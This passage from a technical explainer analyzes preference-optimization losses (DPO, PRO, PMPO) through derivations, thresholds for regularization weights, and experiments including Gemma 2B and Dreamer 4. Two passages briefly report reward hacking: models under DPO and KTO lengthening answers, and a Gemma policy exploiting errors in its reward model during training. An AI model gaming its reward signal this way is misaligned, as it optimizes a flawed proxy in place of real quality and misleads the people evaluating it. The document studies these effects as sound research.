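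A lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same result in terms of gradients. It weights each pair by the true preference probability minus the probability the model predicts. Subtracting one half from both probabilities leaves this weight unchanged and splits it into two terms. The term with the true probability gives the optimizer, and the term with the predicted probability gives the regularizer.

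The gradients are equal here, whereas BCO's theorem gives only an upper bound on the DPO loss, and a policy can lower that bound while the DPO loss rises. The equality also holds for any $p$, including cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent.

### Turning labels into scores

This form of the loss works with any estimate of $s(y)$. For comparisons, the estimate is a response's average win rate against all the labeled responses to the prompt, including itself (counted as a tie), minus one half. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, Guo and colleagues code good as $+\tfrac12$ and bad as $-\tfrac12$, then subtract the average label. Graded scores work the same way.

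The method subtracts the prompt's average label from each response's label because the true scores average to zero, since one response's win is another's loss. Suppose a prompt has four approved answers, each labeled 0.5, and one rejected answer, labeled −0.5. The average label is 0.3, so each approved answer gets a score of 0.2 and the rejected one gets −0.8. When raters approve nearly everything, a rejection is much more informative than an approval.

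The centered labels estimate $2s(y)$ if people compare two responses by rating each separately and tossing a coin when the ratings agree. If raters approve $y$ with probability $a(y)$, then $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(a(y)-a(y')\big)$, so $s(y)$ is half the difference between $a(y)$ and the average approval rate, while the centered label estimates the full difference. The factor of 2 only changes the relative weight of the two terms, which PRO already lets the developer set.

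When each prompt has only one rated response, the average label is that response's own label, and subtracting it leaves zero, as happened to NCA's weights. The loss that Guo and colleagues used for binary labels treats each record separately, so it has to use the label as it is. This is correct for pairs split into single records, because each prompt has one good and one bad response. In a real click log, it amounts to assuming that raters approve half of the answers to every prompt. An approved answer to a question that the model always gets right should score 0, but it gets $\tfrac12$, which brings back the prompt constant.

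### A common shift that changes nothing

With real data, a developer has a few labeled responses per prompt and computes both terms on those, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. This loss does not change when the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses rise or fall by the same amount. Guo and colleagues call this *likelihood underdetermination* and say it causes preferred responses to become less likely under DPO. *Rethinking DPO* similarly points out that the loss can be optimized by lowering the rejected response's probability, regardless of how the preferred response's probability changes.

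They attribute the fault to the regularizer because the optimizer uses absolute log-likelihoods. That seems only partly right. For one pair, the preferred response has a score of $\tfrac14$ and the rejected one $-\tfrac14$, so the optimizer reduces to $-\tfrac{\beta}{8}(\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l))$, and shifting both log-likelihoods by the same amount leaves it unchanged too. The loss lacks a comparison with responses outside the pair. Only the regularizer can add one without new labels, so their remedy still follows.

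This problem does not arise with the population loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's population loss has exactly one optimal policy over a finite set of responses. The proof rewrites the policy in terms of log-ratios that sum to zero and shows that the loss is strictly convex in them.

Guo and colleagues therefore propose computing the optimizer on the labeled responses and the regularizer, weighted by $\kappa$, on every response. If this loss has an optimum $\pi^*$, the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals the same constant $C$ for every unlabeled response. The ratio is above $C$ for responses with a positive score and below $C$ for those with a negative score.

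### The hyper response

No one can sum over every response a language model might write. Sampling extra responses is 10 to 100 times slower than training on existing ones, by the estimate in the PRO paper, and gives only another finite set. PRO instead pools all the unlabeled responses into a single *hyper response*, $H$. Its probability is whatever the labeled responses leave over:

$$\pi(H)=1-\sum_{\text{labeled }y}\pi(y),\qquad r(H)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(H)}$$

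The regularizer then compares each labeled response with the others and with $H$. A theorem in the paper shows that this comparison leaves the optimal probabilities of the labeled responses unchanged. The comparison also fixes the total probability of the pool at $C$ times its starting value, but it doesn't determine how that total is distributed within the pool.

For one pair, with equal weight on all three comparisons, the loss is DPO's plus two penalties:

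$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\log\cosh\frac{r_w-r(H)}{2}+\log\cosh\frac{r_l-r(H)}{2}$$

Guo and colleagues call this version PRO-P and describe it as DPO with invented comparisons, in which people prefer each labeled response to the pool exactly half the time.

Recall the case with responses A, B and C, where people prefer B to A and nobody has rated C. C is then the whole pool. At $\beta=1$, the losses are:

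| | A | B | C | DPO loss | PRO-P loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| Policy 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| PRO-P's optimum | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Policy 1, which moves most of the probability to the unrated response, is now worse than no training. DPO has no optimum here, because its loss keeps falling as B becomes more likely relative to A. PRO-P has an optimum, where the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.42, 1.89 and 0.89 times their original values.

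### How large κ must be

The optimizer lowers the loss at a constant rate, without limit, as a response's log-likelihood moves in the right direction. The regularizer raises the loss, also at a constant rate once the rewards are far apart. $\kappa$ determines which rate is larger, and so whether the loss has an optimum. Guo and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold for $\kappa$ above which it does. For pairs, $\kappa\ge1/\eta^2$ is enough, where $\eta$ is the share of the regularizer's weight on labeled responses. PRO-P uses $\eta=2/3$ and so $\kappa=2.25$.

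The binary version, PRO-B, folds the constants into $\kappa$. The loss on a single record is

$$\mp\tfrac12\,r+\kappa\log\cosh\frac{r-r(H)}{2}$$

with the minus sign for a good response and the plus sign for a bad one. When $r(H)$ is zero, the regularizer stops a bad response from falling forever if $\kappa>1$. At $\kappa=2.5$, the setting used for most of the experiments, the two forces balance at $r=-0.85$. The plain classifier loss has no such floor.

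The appendix of the May 2025 version has two formulas worth checking before copying. It omits the minus sign from the PRO-P loss, so minimizing the printed loss would make the preferred response less likely. It also multiplies both PRO-B's regularizer and its optimizer by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.003$, that would require $\kappa$ above 333, but Guo and colleagues used values from 2.5 to 25. Their general formula and the one above put $\beta$ only on the optimizer.

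### What the pool constrains when responses are long

C had a probability of 0.30 in the toy case, but a real response with a log-likelihood of −40 has a probability of about $4\times10^{-18}$. The pool then holds nearly all the probability both before and after training, so $r(H)$ is zero to within a computer's numerical precision. Guo and colleagues noticed this and set $r(H)=0$ in every experiment they report.

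So the pool places almost no limit on unlabeled text. A reply that starts with a probability of $10^{-10}$ could rise to 0.9 without changing the pool's total. They argue that holding this total fixed stops any one response's probability from rising continually, and that most responses start so low that a moderate rise does little harm. The second argument is reasonable, but the first is weak when the total is practically 1. The pool would matter for very short answers. If the probability of the only labeled answer to a yes-or-no question rises from 0.6 to 0.9, $r(H)$ is $-1.39\beta$.

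Without the pool, PRO-B turns into something familiar. Because $r=\log\sigma(r)-\log\sigma(-r)$, the loss on a good record becomes, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{\kappa+1}{2}\log\sigma(r)-\frac{\kappa-1}{2}\log\sigma(-r)$$

At $\kappa=1$ this is the plain classifier loss with $\delta=0$. Above 1, it is $\kappa$ times that loss with softened labels, so a good response counts as 70% good at $\kappa=2.5$ and 53% good at $\kappa=17.5$. NCA treats the preferred response of a pair similarly. PRO-B therefore keeps the fixed boundary at zero that BCO's reward shift was meant to remove, and adds a stronger pull towards it.

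The pull may still protect unlabeled text indirectly. The same network produces all the responses, and the recorded ones, even the bad ones, are mostly ordinary fluent text. Holding their likelihoods near the starting values should therefore keep the rest of the model's output roughly unchanged. This argument depends on how networks behave, which the theorems do not cover.

### Whether a falling likelihood needs curing

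*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributes falling likelihoods to the network instead of the loss. It argues that the model's embedding geometry, roughly how similarly the network represents the responses, determines whether the preferred response becomes less likely. It warns that the effect can be catastrophic and studies it in models trained to refuse unsafe prompts. The two explanations are compatible, since a loss that permits a common shift does not by itself cause one.

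*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) disputes that the fall is a fault. When good answers can differ in many ways, as in general instruction-following, learning the preference means spreading probability more widely. The preferred responses in the data often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, so they lose some probability. This is a hypothesis, but it gets some support from work summarized in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which found that higher likelihoods don't necessarily mean better performance and can even make it worse. If the hypothesis is right, PRO's anchor is a disadvantage in open-ended chat, where Chen and colleagues also thought DPO might be the better choice.

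### Binary labels on Anthropic-HH

Guo and colleagues tested PRO on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, using Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 pairs of responses compared by people. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. For the binary methods, they split each pair into one good and one bad record. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each new answer with the dataset's preferred one. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the new answer won.

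At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer as training went on, and its win rate fell substantially. KTO's average response grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate dropped by 6.64%. PRO-P and PRO-B stayed close to their initial length and win rate. Guo and colleagues read growing length as a sign of reward hacking, where the model exploits its training signal instead of improving. They suspect that KTO suffers because its gradient is tiny on good responses with very low rewards, a weakness that Jung and colleagues criticized.

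The judge was asked which answer was more "helpful, harmless and concise", so a method that lengthens answers loses partly because its answers are longer. Guo and colleagues also chose $\kappa=2.5$ so that PRO-B would match PRO-P on the test set, which gave PRO-B a small advantage that the other methods didn't have.

They also used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback to check that likelihoods behave as the theory predicts. Under DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred responses rose at first and then kept falling, while under PRO and NCA they stayed positive throughout.

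### Keeping 1% of one label

In the hardest test, Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the good responses from Anthropic-HH, leaving about 1,700 good records and 170,000 bad ones. To balance the classes, they multiplied the loss on the good records by 100. With the $\beta$ that worked best on the full dataset, PRO-B won only 5.57% of contests and KTO 22.56%. Both models produced a lot of repeated and meaningless text.

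Raising $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold did not rescue them, but raising $\kappa$ rescued PRO-B. The second column gives the point at which the two forces on a bad response balance, assuming that $\beta$ stayed at 0.003:

| $\kappa$ | Fall in log-likelihood at balance | Win rate, 1% of good kept | Win rate, 1% of bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 282 nats | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| 10 | 67 nats | 35.24% | 50.64% |
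| 17.5 | 38 nats | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| 25 | 27 nats | 52.02% | 47.94% |

For a response of 100 tokens, a fall of 282 nats is 2.8 nats per token, enough to wreck fluent text, whereas a fall of 38 nats is 0.38 per token. But the balance point cannot be the whole explanation, because raising $\beta$ to 0.03 at $\kappa=2.5$ did not help, even though it would put the balance point at 28 nats, almost the same as $\kappa=25$ does.

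Guo and colleagues point to the strength of the regularizer's pull. A larger $\beta$ makes the regularizer reach its maximum force sooner, and a larger $\kappa$ raises that maximum. The push on a bad record is always 0.5, while the regularizer can pull back with at most 1.25 at $\kappa=2.5$ and 8.75 at $\kappa=17.5$. This probably matters more when training is uneven, as it is here, because with 64 records per batch, just over half the batches contain no good record, and each good record is weighted a hundredfold.

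The best result, 57.21%, is higher than the 53.37% that PRO-B reached with all the data. The full-data run used $\kappa=2.5$, and a larger value might have improved it too, so the comparison doesn't show that discarding good responses helps. The experiment does show that training can rely on bad responses if something limits how far the model moves. The right strength for that limit has to be found by trial, since PRO-B at its default setting did much worse than KTO.

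The opposite test, with 1% of the bad responses, was easy. KTO had a win rate of 48.33% with no special tuning, and PRO-B stayed between 47.83% and 50.64% across the values of $\kappa$ tested. Most of the data consisted of good responses, so training was close to ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues conclude that unlearning bad responses is harder than learning good ones.

The paper was revised in December 2025, after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 accepted it. The published abstract claims "consistent superiority" over existing methods for all three kinds of feedback. For binary feedback, the table supports the narrower claim that PRO-B was far better than KTO when good responses were scarce and $\kappa$ was tuned, and about as good as KTO when bad responses were scarce.

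## Expectation-maximization objectives for good-only, bad-only or mixed labels

PRO pushes each labeled response with a constant force and uses a separate term to keep the policy near the reference model. PMPO, which appeared seven months earlier, has the same two parts. Its derivation starts from an older aim in reinforcement learning, making a good outcome as probable as possible, and involves neither DPO nor a classifier.

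### Payoffs as multipliers

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analyzed the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton introduced in 1989. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the probability of each action by that action's payoff and divides by the average payoff. For the prompt with two equally likely responses, A and B, which raters approve 80% and 20% of the time, the average approval rate is 50%. The rule therefore raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers B's to 0.2, which increases the average approval rate to 68%.

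Such a step can never lower the approval rate. Write $s(x,y)$ again for the chance that raters approve a response and $S(x)$ for its average over the reference model's responses. After one step the rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s^2]}{S}=S+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{S}$$

and a variance is never negative. In the example it is 0.09, which gives the gain of 0.18. Dayan and Hinton emphasize that the guarantee holds even when the rule changes the parameters a lot, whereas gradient ascent promises an improvement only for small steps. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure from 1977 for fitting models with unobserved variables. Roboticists later generalized the idea. In *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007), they reduce learning from immediate rewards to a regression in which each example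 counts in proportion to its reward.

### The lower bound and its two steps

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, which is the PMPO paper under its other title, apply EM to labeled responses. For each prompt, the quantity to maximize is the log-probability that the policy's response is good:

$$\log P_\pi(\text{good}\,|\,x)=\log\sum_y\pi(y|x)\,s(x,y)$$

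Nobody can compute a sum over every possible response. But for any distribution $q$ over responses, the quantity splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log P_\pi(\text{good}\,|\,x)=\sum_y q(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)\,s(x,y)}{q(y|x)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,\text{good})\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,\text{good})$ is the policy's distribution over responses, given that raters approve them. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the quantity we want.

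The expectation step, or E-step, fixes the policy at the reference model and chooses $q$ to make the bound tight. The gap closes when the KL term is zero, which by Bayes' rule means

$$\hat q(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,s(x,y)}{S(x)}$$

This is the relative payoff rule, with the chance of approval as the payoff. The maximization step, or M-step, then holds $\hat q$ fixed and changes the policy to raise the bound. Only one term of the bound depends on the policy:

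$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\hat q(y|x)\log\pi(y|x)$$

The M-step is therefore weighted maximum likelihood. If the developer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on the reference model's own responses, the approved responses are already samples from $\hat q$, so the M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on them. Because the bound equals the true objective at the start of the step, any increase in the bound increases the objective by at least as much.

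A developer who has scores $r^*$ instead of labels can set $s$ proportional to $\exp(r^*/\tau)$. The target $\hat q$ is then the same KL-penalized optimum that the derivation of DPO starts from, and the weights on several responses to one prompt are the softmax weights of NCA.

### A milder target than the classifier's

The EM target multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the probability of "good", while the classifier's target multiplies them by the odds of "good" raised to the power $1/\beta$. In the example with A and B, the EM target gives A a probability of 0.80, and the classifier's target at $\beta=1$ gives it 0.94. At $\beta=0.1$, the classifier's target favors a response with 90% approval over one with 50% by a factor of about 3.5 billion, while the EM target favors it by a factor of 1.8. EM also cannot multiply any response's probability by more than $1/S(x)$, so on a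 prompt where raters approve half of the answers, no answer's probability can more than double.

Repeating the procedure makes the policy sharper. The developer makes the trained policy the new reference model, samples new responses, labels them and runs the two steps again. After $n$ exact rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,s^n$, so $n$ plays the same role as $1/\beta$. Two rounds take A to 0.94. Ten rounds increase the factor from 1.8 to 357, still far below 3.5 billion. With a fixed log of old ratings, only the first round is possible.

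The M-step also has a consequence for how much each prompt counts. A team from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and other institutions prove in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the gradient of the log-probability of success is the average gradient over successful samples only. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the success probability $p$ itself. Since

$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\cdots$$

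and the first term is $p-1$, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first-order part of the log objective. In practice, the difference is one division. With $N$ sampled answers of which $K$ are right, the ordinary method divides the sum over right answers by $N$, and the likelihood method divides it by $K$. A problem that the model solves in 1 of 100 attempts then counts as much as one it solves in 90 of 100, instead of a ninetieth as much.

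The team report that their method beat the standard ones on every model and task they tested. On mathematics, it made test-time scaling up to 20 times as efficient as with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) contains a related result: fine-tuning on correct answers found by rejection sampling amounts to maximizing something close to the logarithm of the success rate. For PMPO, this means that pooling all good records into one average changes the objective, because prompts with many approved answers then dominate. The derivation calls for averaging within each prompt first.

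### Learning from bad responses alone

Good-only training throws the bad responses away. To use them, Abdolmaleki and colleagues write the chance of "good" as one minus the chance of "bad". Since $s=1-(1-s)$, the E-step's target is

$$\hat q(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\big[1-(1-s(x,y))\big]}{S(x)}$$

Put this into the M-step and the sum splits in two:

$$\frac1S\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\log\pi(y|x)\;-\;\frac1S\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(1-s(x,y))\log\pi(y|x)$$

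The first sum equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, because the reference model doesn't change. The second is $(1-S)$ times the average log-likelihood of the bad responses. Multiplying everything by $S/(1-S)$, which doesn't move the optimum for a given prompt, leaves

$$\max_\pi\;-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),\qquad\lambda=\frac{1}{1-S(x)}$$

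The KL term, which other methods add as a precaution, therefore follows from the derivation here, along with its direction and weight. The bad responses determine what the policy should remove, and the KL term determines everything it should keep.

The weight depends on the prompt, since $1-S(x)$ is the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. The prompt constant appears again here. For simplicity, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the prompt-dependent weight with one tunable $\lambda$ for all prompts. A developer who knows how many responses each prompt received could avoid this approximation by dividing the sum over bad responses by the total number of responses to that prompt, good and bad. The exact KL weight is then 1 for every prompt.

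Bad responses can give the same training signal as good ones. At the start of a round, the policy equals the reference model, and the average gradient of the log-likelihood over all its responses is zero because the probabilities sum to one. So $S$ times the average gradient on good responses equals $-(1-S)$ times the average gradient on bad ones. Raising the likelihood of good responses and lowering that of bad ones therefore give the same update, apart from sampling noise and a scale factor.

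### The combined objective and a four-response example

With both kinds of label, PMPO mixes the two forms with a weight $\alpha$ on the good responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0$ gives fine-tuning on good responses, and $\alpha=0$ gives the bad-only form. (The last update rule in the paper's appendix has a misplaced sign, and a developer who maximized it as printed would reward the policy for leaving the reference model. The formula in the main text is correct.)

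Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two are always bad. Then $S=0.7$, and the EM target divides the first two probabilities by 0.7 and sets the others to zero. Training on the bad responses alone gives these optimal policies:

| | Response 1 (good) | Response 2 (good) | Response 3 (bad) | Response 4 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
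| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| EM target | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad only, $\lambda=1/0.3=3.33$ | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad only, $\lambda=5$ | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Bad only, $\lambda=10$ | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Bad only, $\lambda=2$ | no finite optimum | | | |

At $\lambda=3.33$ the policy recovers the target exactly from bad responses alone. At higher values it removes only part of the bad probability. At $\lambda=2$ the term that lowers the likelihood of bad responses outweighs the KL term at every distance, so their log-likelihoods fall without limit. This does little harm in a table of four numbers, because the bad probabilities should be near zero anyway. In a network, the unlimited fall also lowers the likelihood of other text. At $\lambda=0$ the objective fails even in the table, because nothing in it determines where the freed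 probability should go.

### How large λ must be

The objective is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so its optimum has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\frac{\lambda+\alpha\,\dfrac{s}{S}-(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{1-s}{1-S}}{\lambda+2\alpha-1}$$

This makes sense only if the numerator is nonnegative for every response. When labels are certain, the condition is $\lambda\ge(1-\alpha)/(1-S)$. When $\lambda$ equals this bound, every $\alpha$ gives the EM target, so the mixing weight affects only the noise of the estimate.

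Abdolmaleki and colleagues give a different rule, $\lambda>1-\alpha$, and their poster for the ICLR 2025 conference suggests a weight of at least 1 for bad-only training. Here is the exact threshold for several shares of bad responses:

| Share of bad responses | Threshold, bad only | Threshold, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.56 |
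| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row is the paper's rule. When the labels are certain, this rule is enough only if every response is bad, and then the best policy is the reference model because there is no good response to move towards. Noisy labels lower the threshold. For bad-only training, the threshold is the worst response's rejection rate divided by the average rejection rate, which is 1.6 for the pair with approval rates of 80% and 20%. Mixing in the good labels lowers it further, to 0.6 for that pair at $\alpha=0.5$.

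The paper's usual settings are $\lambda=2$ for bad-only training and $\lambda=0.5$ with $\alpha=0.5$ for training on both labels. In most of its experiments, half of the responses are bad by construction, so the bad-only setting exactly equals its threshold when labels are certain, and the mixed setting is half its threshold.

With a single $\lambda$, the update is also too small for some prompts. If the model fails 99% of the time, the EM target makes each good response 100 times as likely, while bad-only training at $\lambda=2$ only doubles its probability. If every attempt fails, the optimum for $\lambda>1$ is to leave the model unchanged on that prompt. Progress can then come only from generalization from other prompts or from pushing the model away from the specific failures in the log.

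### Why the KL term has to be computed token by token

BCO and KTO both need only the log-likelihood of each recorded response. PMPO needs more. Suppose a prompt has one record, a bad one, and a developer estimates the KL term from that same response, as $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)-\log\pi(y|x)$. The whole objective collapses to

$$(\lambda-1)\log\pi(y|x)+\text{constant}$$

At $\lambda=2$ this is fine-tuning on the bad response. Below 1 it is an unlimited push against it. Neither has any anchor.

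PMPO instead computes the KL divergence exactly at each position of the response, over the whole vocabulary, and sums the results. This takes little extra compute because both models already output a probability for every possible next token, but it requires the reference model's full output at each position, not just one stored number per response. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence over whole responses as long as the reference model wrote the response.

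The calculation at one position shows what this buys. Let the reference model give the recorded token a probability $p$. With one bad record, the best policy gives that token

$$\frac{\lambda p-1}{\lambda-1}$$

provided that $\lambda p>1$. At $\lambda=2$ a token with $p=0.9$ falls to 0.8, and one with $p=0.6$ falls to 0.2. A token with $p$ of 0.5 or less heads for zero. The bad response therefore loses most of its probability where the reference model had real alternatives, and the near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a common word, mostly survive. It also means that on a single record the threshold no longer protects unlikely tokens. The theory is about averages over many responses, and with one record per prompt the finite length of training has to do part of the job.

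Abdolmaleki and colleagues list this dependence as the main limitation, since without an exact KL a developer needs enough samples from the reference model. They also compare the penalty with that of identity preference optimization (IPO), a paired method that replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared penalty. The parts of the two losses that raise or lower the probability of labeled responses are the same up to a constant, but IPO's penalty averages to the variance of the log-ratio between reference model and policy, while PMPO's averages to its mean. IPO measures that variance only on the recorded pair, so like DPO it doesn't detect when both responses become less likely together. PMPO's penalty also covers the unrecorded tokens.

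### Constant weights

Without a sigmoid, a response keeps its full weight after the policy has learned it. A good response with a logit of 4 has a weight of 0.02 in the classifier loss but 1 (times $\alpha$) here. Only the KL term slows the policy down, and it grows as the policy moves.

This helps when labels are noisy because, much as under KTO, a mislabeled response gets no extra weight for appearing misclassified. However, nothing in the objective stops good-only training with $\lambda=0$ before the policy has memorized the good records. PMPO also drops the reward shift, so the argument about where the boundary lies no longer applies. Instead, it requires choosing $\lambda$, whose right value depends on the failure rate.

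Mismatched prompts still matter, but less. Suppose coding supplies 80% of the bad records, 20% of the good ones, and half of the prompts in the KL term, with writing supplying the rest. The threshold for $\lambda$ is then four times as high on coding prompts as on writing prompts. The policy still prefers good answers to bad ones on both topics, but a shared $\lambda$ large enough for coding makes training too cautious on writing, while one suited to writing leaves the coding loss with no lower bound.

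### Control tasks and the sweep over λ

Most of the experiments by Abdolmaleki and colleagues are in control, the field where PMPO's predecessors were developed. The simplest use three standard test functions with known minima. At each iteration the policy proposes four points, and the better two count as good and the other two as bad. Training on only the good points, only the bad points or both found the minimum of all three functions.

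They then ran experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that must run, walk or handle objects. A second network estimated the value of each action, and the top two of four proposed actions again counted as good. PMPO matched or beat MPO, the earlier EM method it builds on, which uses the values as weights instead of turning them into labels. Bad-only training did well with the KL term but collapsed quickly without it. DPO worked well when they divided the actions into discrete bins. With Gaussian policies, which output a mean and a spread, it needed $\beta=20$ and learned slowly.

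The sweep covered $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Bad-only training needed a value above 1. With both labels, the model could learn over a wider range but generally needed a value above 0.5 for the best results. Good-only training was insensitive to $\lambda$.

These values agree with the paper's rule and are about half of the exact threshold for certain labels. This probably has more to do with the setting than the algebra. The reference policy was refreshed every few steps, so a run seldom lasted long enough for a missing floor to matter. A Gaussian policy also cannot delete one action and can only move or change its width. When $\lambda$ is below 1 in bad-only training, the total push away from the data exceeds the total pull towards it, and the Gaussian can improve the objective by widening forever. This particular failure goes away when $\lambda$ is above 1.

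### Robot stacking from a fixed dataset

The experiment closest to a log of thumbs-up clicks concerns a simulated robot arm that stacks colored blocks. Each situation in the data has one action and one label. The dataset had 140,000 episodes from an earlier training run. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all of them and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Here the KL term could not be exact, so they estimated it from all 140,000 episodes. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ on samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same as imitating those samples, so "imitation" is the KL term:

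| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

They attribute the low score from good actions alone to the small number of good examples in the labeled part. The closed form shows why adding imitation didn't help. With $\alpha=1$ and certain labels, the optimal policy keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$ of each bad action's original probability, or half at $\lambda=1$. However many good actions are labeled, the bad ones remain as long as the policy also imitates them. Bad labels can remove them without affecting the useful behavior in the unlabeled episodes.

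Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The result fairly shows that bad labels can make a polluted dataset usable, but the gap between 27 and 77 is not an estimate of how much thumbs-down clicks help in general.

### Gemma 2B and the late reward hacking

The language experiments used the pretrained version of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and about 500,000 prompts from a public collection of chat conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two were labeled "good" and the bottom two "bad". One pass through the prompts took roughly 4,000 steps.

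Using both labels raised the reward faster than using either alone, and was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst responses. Bad-only training worked when $\lambda$ was large enough. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model to the original Gemma on held-out prompts.

Partway through training, the win rate dropped because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. This happened first in the version trained on both labels. A method that optimizes a flawed reward faster will also exploit its errors sooner, so the speed advantage is hard to interpret as a gain in quality. PMPO's KL term evidently did not prevent this. When the reference policy is refreshed, the term limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from the original model.

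The labels in this experiment also differ from those a product collects. The experiment ranks four responses to each prompt and labels the top two good and the bottom two bad, even when all four are fine. Every prompt therefore has a failure rate of 50%, so one $\lambda$ suits them all. In real ratings the failure rate varies between prompts, which complicates every single-response method. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call their language results strong evidence of effectiveness. The results are good evidence that bad-only training can be stable, but weaker evidence that the method works with real ratings of single answers.

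### Dreamer 4 and the sign of the advantage

The most prominent later use of PMPO is outside language. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It first learns a world model, which predicts what the screen will show after each action, and then practices inside that model without interacting with the game.

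The agent practices in imagined situations using PMPO as its loss. It compares each situation's return with its value network's prediction and uses only the sign of the difference. Situations that went at least as well as predicted form the good set, and the rest form the bad set. The loss averages over each set separately and, with $\alpha=0.5$, gives both equal weight. Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO because ignoring the size of the difference gives equal attention to tasks with different reward scales, without any normalization. They found the balance between the loss terms highly robust, since all of them are log-likelihoods or KL divergences in the same unit.

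Hafner and colleagues reversed the KL penalty to $0.3\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})$, where the prior is a frozen copy of the policy after imitation learning. The original direction penalizes the policy for dropping actions the reference model takes. The reversed direction penalizes it for taking actions the prior would hardly ever take, which they wanted in order to keep behavior reasonable. But the reversed penalty stays finite as an action's probability goes to zero, so no value of $\lambda$ sets a lower bound on the probability of a bad action. The method still works because its actions come from the policy in training. An action that has become rare seldom appears in the imagined play and is seldom pushed down further. A developer with a fixed log of bad responses should keep the original direction, because training keeps pushing those responses down however rare they become.

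Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated the recordings with the help of Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. Training in the world model improved on imitation by more at harder milestones. These comparisons are between reinforcement learning and imitation, so they don't show whether another reinforcement learning loss would have done as well as PMPO. An unofficial reproduction, *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, also trains its policy with PMPO, on a simulated task of catching a ball in a cup.

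### How much should bad responses count?

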